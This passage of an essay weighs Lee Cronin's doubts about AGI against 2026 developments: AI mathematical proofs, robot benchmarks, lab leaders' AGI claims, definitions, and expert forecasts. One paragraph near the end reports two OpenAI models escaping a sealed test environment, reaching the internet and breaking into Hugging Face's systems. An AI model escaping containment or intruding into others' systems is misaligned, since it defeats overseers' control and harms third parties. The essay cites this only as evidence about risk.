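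It is only one task, though, and most human researchers would not have reinvented the method either. The contrast with mathematics may come from feedback. A proof checker can quickly establish with certainty whether an attempt is correct, while a training experiment is slow, expensive and noisy. Williams suggests that the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems may not carry over to planning a wedding. If so, machines can produce novelty, but only in some fields, which is a weaker limit than the one Cronin described.

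### Robots

Cronin also told Fridman that people, unlike a ChatGPT cluster, are "autonomous and embodied intelligence". AI systems now control both simulated and physical robots. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, November 2026). The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, from the same month, described a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts with 96% success.

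Neither result shows whether intelligence needs a body. To show that it does, researchers would have to find something that systems with bodies can learn but otherwise similar systems without bodies cannot. The simulated test suggests that a model can learn a lot about moving a body without having developed in one, but nobody knows whether its 39 failures came from that lack or from a more ordinary cause. The factory robot did its job well, but that isn't evidence that having arms made its software more intelligent. The Riemann proof is a bigger problem for Cronin's view, because Claude helped to find it without having a body.

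### What would count as passing

Cronin gave two versions of his test within about half a minute. In the first, he wanted a system to produce novelty that he "didn't see in its training set". If that means a correct result that appears nowhere in the training data, AI systems have passed. The Riemann proof is the clearest case. It counts despite the human contribution because Claude contributed steps that Alpöge had not thought of.

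Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, describes a fellow researcher who told him, within a week of the news, that AI cannot be creative because it has never come up with a question as good as Riemann's. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. Cronin could fairly say that he set his standard before the news, since his post of March 2025 already complained that AI doesn't find its own problems. But finding problems is a different test from the one he offered in 2023, and if the question has to be as good as Riemann's, nearly every mathematician who ever lived would fail.

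The second version, with the full audit trail, is harder to interpret. If it only means that nobody could have foreseen the output in practice, the test is far too easy. Cronin said that cellular automata, simple programs that repeatedly update a grid of cells by a fixed rule, are "mining novelty in the future", because with some rules nobody can tell what will happen without running them. Programs with those rules would pass the test, but he presumably doesn't think they are intelligent.

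If the audit trail includes the model's software, its settings and every random number it used, no program on an ordinary computer could pass the test, because anyone with that record could in principle run the model again and get the same output. Even a program that found a cure for every disease would fail, so the test would no longer measure discovery.

If Cronin means that anything derived from past data is disqualified, human discoveries fail his test too. Riemann started from a link between the zeta function and the primes that Euler had found a century earlier, and Alpöge and Claude started from Stepanov. This reading also conflicts with Cronin's own account of novelty. He told Fridman that genuine novelty comes from bringing together things with different histories, and that greater differences produce more novelty. Combining two quite different ideas to prove the Riemann hypothesis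 fits that description very well.

Cronin does not seem to have responded publicly to the proof or the other results. The post in which he reportedly called AI systems tools without intelligence came about a month after the HAWK attack and nearly three months before the proof.

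## AGI announcements, definitions and forecasts

Shortly after Cronin's post, two of the best-known executives in the industry said that AGI was here. Others had already come close to saying so. In January 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a blog post, *Reflections*, that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he tried to calm people down two weeks later, after a rumor spread on X that OpenAI had already achieved AGI in secret. By March, Altman saw AGI "coming into view", while many researchers saw such claims as marketing spin, according to *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025).

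The claims grew bolder in 2026. In April, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that the debate about how far text models can go was over and that "it is going to go to AGI" (Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). On July 25, Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", a term for the point where AI progress becomes too fast for people to follow. Riemer and Peter (2026) argue in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* that he is wrong.

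OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. At the press briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Live Science quotes Brockman as adding that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about now, and that "it might be about this model". He stated his own opinion more firmly: "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". Both remarks appear in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) by the AGI Society, which organizes a long-running research conference on AGI.

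### Cronin on the lab leaders

Cronin's known replies are to the industry in general, and the clearest came before all these statements. In December 2023 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that we are "unnecessarily fetishizing really cool outputs", because "that's what people want to sell us". When Fridman said the scale of AI's possible impact was nerve-wracking, Cronin answered, "But that's what the big companies want you to think."

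Cronin suspected companies of gaining from awe and from fear. He offered no evidence, and in the same conversation he said he respected many of the people at OpenAI and Meta. The suspicion is reasonable, since Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train their models on and OpenAI needs investors. These incentives are a good reason not to take Huang's or Altman's claims on trust, but they aren't evidence of what Astra can do.

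Cronin's January 2026 interview with Wes Roth and Dylan Curious is titled "Sam Altman Is Delusional", but the title alone doesn't show that Cronin used the word. The technology site Geeky Gadgets reported in a summary of the interview that he called predictions of imminent superintelligence "speculative at best and delusional at worst". That is the site's wording, not a quotation from Cronin, and it describes the predictions rather than Altman. According to the same summary, he also objected to promises of infinite abundance and prophecies of doom.

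### What the word means

The AGI Society points out that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, test or threshold for AGI. Cronin's complaint that nobody knows what AGI is therefore applies at least as much to the people announcing it as to anyone else.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". One could check, at least roughly, whether Astra meets that definition by finding out how much paid work it can do unsupervised, but it is much harder to check whether we are in an era.

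Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) described how a small group of researchers adopted the term AGI when talk of building thinking machines could ruin a reputation. Those researchers expected AGI first and superintelligence later, but the host of a World Economic Forum podcast introduced AGI itself as "smarter than humans at just about everything".

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that people who say "AGI" often mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine is conscious or has a soul. He distinguishes how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. On that view, AGI arrived some years ago, and he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig said so in a 2023 essay.

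Cronin said in December of the same year that he had seen no evidence of AGI. He and Agüera y Arcas were looking at the same generation of models, so much of their disagreement is about the meaning of "AGI". They also disagree about what the models learn. Agüera y Arcas thinks a model can't get good at predicting text without learning a great deal about the world, and that this knowledge lets it do things it wasn't directly trained to do, while Cronin thinks it only fills in gaps between examples.

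According to Geeky Gadgets, Cronin's requirements for intelligence now include consciousness and free will as well as senses, memory and imagination. If the report is accurate, he is making the demand that Agüera y Arcas complains about. A machine could then do every job in the economy and still not count as intelligent because it wasn't conscious. Huang's claim that AGI has arrived and Cronin's claim that AI has no intelligence could both be true.

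Requiring AGI to be conscious would protect Cronin's view from almost any test result, but it would also make the view less relevant to people who ask whether AGI is near. They usually want to know what will happen to their work, or whether they are in danger. If an unconscious machine can do everything they were worried about, hearing that it isn't AGI won't reassure them much.

### Astra and the proposed tests

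The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the years, noting that none is generally accepted. They range from Alan Turing's Imitation Game, in which a machine has to converse like a human, to a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Another test, the Lovelace Test, requires a machine to originate something that its designers can't explain through its design. This closely resembles Cronin's demand for novelty that he couldn't predict from a full audit trail, and it raises the same question of how much the designers may know. The society could cite evidence only from earlier GPT models for both the Lovelace Test and the Imitation Game.

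The most useful result is on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from an organization called ARC Prize. It puts a system into unfamiliar environments with no instructions in words. The system has to explore, infer what the goal is, work out how the environment behaves, and plan its actions. ARC Prize ran Astra under two set-ups:

| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard software, the same for every company's models | 62.7% |
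| An adapter that keeps OpenAI's reasoning state from one request to the next | 99.9% |

A system playing through an environment makes many separate requests to the model, and without the adapter, Astra loses its earlier reasoning between requests. The standard set-up is better for comparing companies because it treats them all the same. But 99.9% is the fairer measure of what Astra can do, since human players also keep their thoughts between moves.

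Cronin said in 2023 that current machine learning can "never help you understand what's happening in the future without training examples". He also asked Fridman how one can tell trial and error from new knowledge, and answered that knowledge comes from forming an explanation and then testing it. ARC-AGI-3 is a decent small-scale test of that process, and Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Blind trial and error would have taken many more. A defender of Cronin can say that the environments are games that call for only small explanations, far simpler than those in physics, but the result is still hard to reconcile with his word "never".

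A near-perfect score doesn't make Astra an AGI, and ARC Prize itself warns against reading it that way. Live Science reports that independent researchers and benchmark creators attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimization, meaning careful tuning of the model's instructions. That is a serious concern for scores that a company reports for itself, but less so for ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize ran and where Astra scored above 60% even with the standard software.

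Astra's other results are uneven. OpenAI reports scores of 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. If AGI means outperforming people at most paid work, the lower scores matter more than the mathematics score.

The "general" in AGI is also supposed to describe a single system, so achievements spread across several systems, however impressive, don't show that any one of them is AGI. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came out within days of the September statements. But the AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model found the solution, and Astra formalized and verified it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis two months later involved a different company's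 model.

Astra is clearly general in Agüera y Arcas's sense, but nobody has shown that it meets the definition in OpenAI's charter. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularized the term "AGI", gives a reasonable summary of the position in between. He told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

Joscha Bach, who also thinks today's machines fall short, sets a stranger standard. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than us, have read far less, and reason much better. This is a fair complaint about how wastefully current models learn, but as a definition of general intelligence it would exclude every human.

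### LeCun's objection to "general"

Like Cronin, Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, dislikes the term AGI. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Cronin endorsed LeCun's comparison of AI regulation to regulating jet engines before anyone had invented them.

Cronin and LeCun have quite different reasons. LeCun has long argued that human intelligence isn't general. He says evolution made us good at a limited range of problems, and we think of ourselves as general because we seldom notice the problems we can't conceive of. He prefers to talk about human-level AI. Cronin takes people as his standard of generality and his one example of an AGI, which would be a mistake if LeCun is right.

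A change of vocabulary would satisfy LeCun but not Cronin, who objects that we don't understand human intelligence either. They also disagree about the remedy. LeCun doubts that language models will reach human level and wants to replace them with models that learn how the physical world works. Those would run on ordinary computers, so his doubts about language models don't support Cronin's claim about hardware.

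### The anti-gravity argument

In his best-known argument against estimating the risk from AGI, Cronin told Fridman that we can work out the probability of an asteroid hitting the Earth because it has happened before and we know the mechanism. For AGI "we have no mechanism", so we don't know its probability. He compared worrying about AGI to worrying about "AG", or anti-gravity. We might wake up one day to find that somebody had discovered it, the atmosphere would float away, and we would all die. Cronin argued that nobody can say how likely this is and nobody worries about it, and he saw no reason to treat AGI differently.

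One difference between AGI and anti-gravity is that brains, as Cronin himself says, are physical objects that produce general intelligence, while no known object produces anti-gravity. Cronin also expects AGI to arrive eventually, which he would presumably not say about anti-gravity.

Another difference is that AI systems have improved on test after test, whereas nobody has built a machine that cancels 5% of its own weight, then one that cancels 40%. People can argue about what the tests measure, but the improvement gives them at least something to extrapolate from. Even in 2023, engineers also knew how to train models and knew that larger ones usually did better, although they couldn't explain in detail why this worked.

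The argument also sets too high a standard for assigning a probability. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike by counting craters and computing orbits, but people also have to estimate the chance of many things that have never happened, such as a first crewed landing on Mars by 2040 or a war between two particular countries. They look at trends, similar cases and what has to go right, then choose a number that reflects their confidence. That number is much less reliable than an asteroid calculation and can be badly wrong, but people who refuse to give one still have to decide how much to spend on preparation.

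Cronin does hold such estimates. If someone had offered him an even bet in December 2023 that AGI would arrive within a year, he would surely have bet against it, since he had just said that it wasn't coming "anytime soon". He therefore judged the probability to be low. If the lack of a mechanism ruled out any estimate, it would rule out this one too.

His 0% for "AGI doom" has a problem of its own. In probability theory, evidence *E* changes the probability of a hypothesis *D* according to Bayes' rule:

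$$P(D\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid D)\,P(D)}{P(E)}$$

If the starting probability *P*(*D*) is zero, the right-hand side is zero whatever the evidence, so nothing could change the mind of someone who means 0% literally. Cronin doesn't seem to mean it literally. He said in the same interview that he never says never, and he described what would persuade him that a machine was intelligent. He probably meant that the risk is too small to bother with.

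Cronin mentioned that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had reportedly put the risk at 2%, and asked whether anyone would get into a lift with a 2% chance of dying. He meant that people who give such figures can't really believe them. But the example also weakens his case, because it shows that small probabilities of death matter a great deal. Most people wouldn't take a lift with a 0.1% chance of killing them either, so to dismiss the danger, Cronin needs a reason to think the risk is far below 0.1%.

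Cronin argued from biology that a virus that is too deadly kills everything around it and then dies out because it has nothing left to spread through. He said this is why no virus has ended all life on Earth. Fridman replied that killing all humans would be a much smaller task than ending all life. Cronin conceded that a bad actor could engineer something bad, but thought that "we would see it coming" and be able to respond. His argument supports a low probability of human extinction, and it depends on people noticing the threat in time.

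Riemer and Peter recount that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed environment during an internal security test, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but it makes it harder to be certain that people will always foresee problems with AI.

### "Not soon" and the forecasts

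Cronin's doubt in 2023 that AGI was coming "anytime soon" was not unusual. That autumn, a couple of months before the interview, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Taken together, the respondents gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047 (Grace et al., *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

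His estimate of zero was much further from the mainstream. Depending on the question's wording, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 5% or 10%.

Dates for AGI vary enormously, and part of the reason is that they are dates for different things:

| Who | What counts | When |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | A model that can take on open-ended tasks through language | Already here by 2023 |
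| Huang | Not specified | September 2026 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2116 |
| Cronin | Truly unpredictable novelty | Not "anytime soon" (said in 2023) |

Agüera y Arcas's date and the survey's 2047 can be more than twenty years apart without anyone being wrong about the technology, because they can rest on different definitions of AGI. An open-ended system may still be worse than a skilled human at a particular job, such as plumbing.

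The forecasts of 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation should have been about the same. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and both questions asked about feasibility, not adoption by employers. Definitions can't explain the 69-year gap. Most likely, people imagine different things when they hear "task" and "occupation", and few of them have a settled date in mind.

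A change of wording can move an expert forecast by most of a lifetime, which supports Cronin's skepticism better than the anti-gravity comparison does and makes the exact year too unreliable to plan around. The forecasts are still somewhat informative. Experts gave substantial probability to dates in this century under both wordings, and the 50% date for tasks was 13 years earlier than in the same group's survey the year before.

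Forecasts also change with the news. In a podcast episode recorded in January 2026, Wiblin describes how expected timelines to transformative AGI shortened in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3. In the second half of that year, they grew longer than they had been before those models appeared. The mathematical results of 2026 then arrived well before most forecasters expected. Proofs aren't AGI, but these results suggest that the longer timelines of late 2025 may have been an overcorrection.

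Cronin's own forecast is hard to assess because he named neither a year nor a task. It was already wrong when he made it by Agüera y Arcas's definition, but it has held up so far by the survey's, since machines still can't do every task better than people after three years.

Many researchers still shared Cronin's doubts about the present route in 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, mostly AI researchers, for its *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. About three quarters thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Brockman said the opposite in April 2026, calling the matter definitively settled. It can't have been settled by then, since he was still describing something that was "going to" happen, but the systems released since the survey are stronger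 evidence for his view than anything the respondents had seen. The survey question was also about methods, so a respondent could believe that AGI needs new algorithms and still expect them to run on existing chips.
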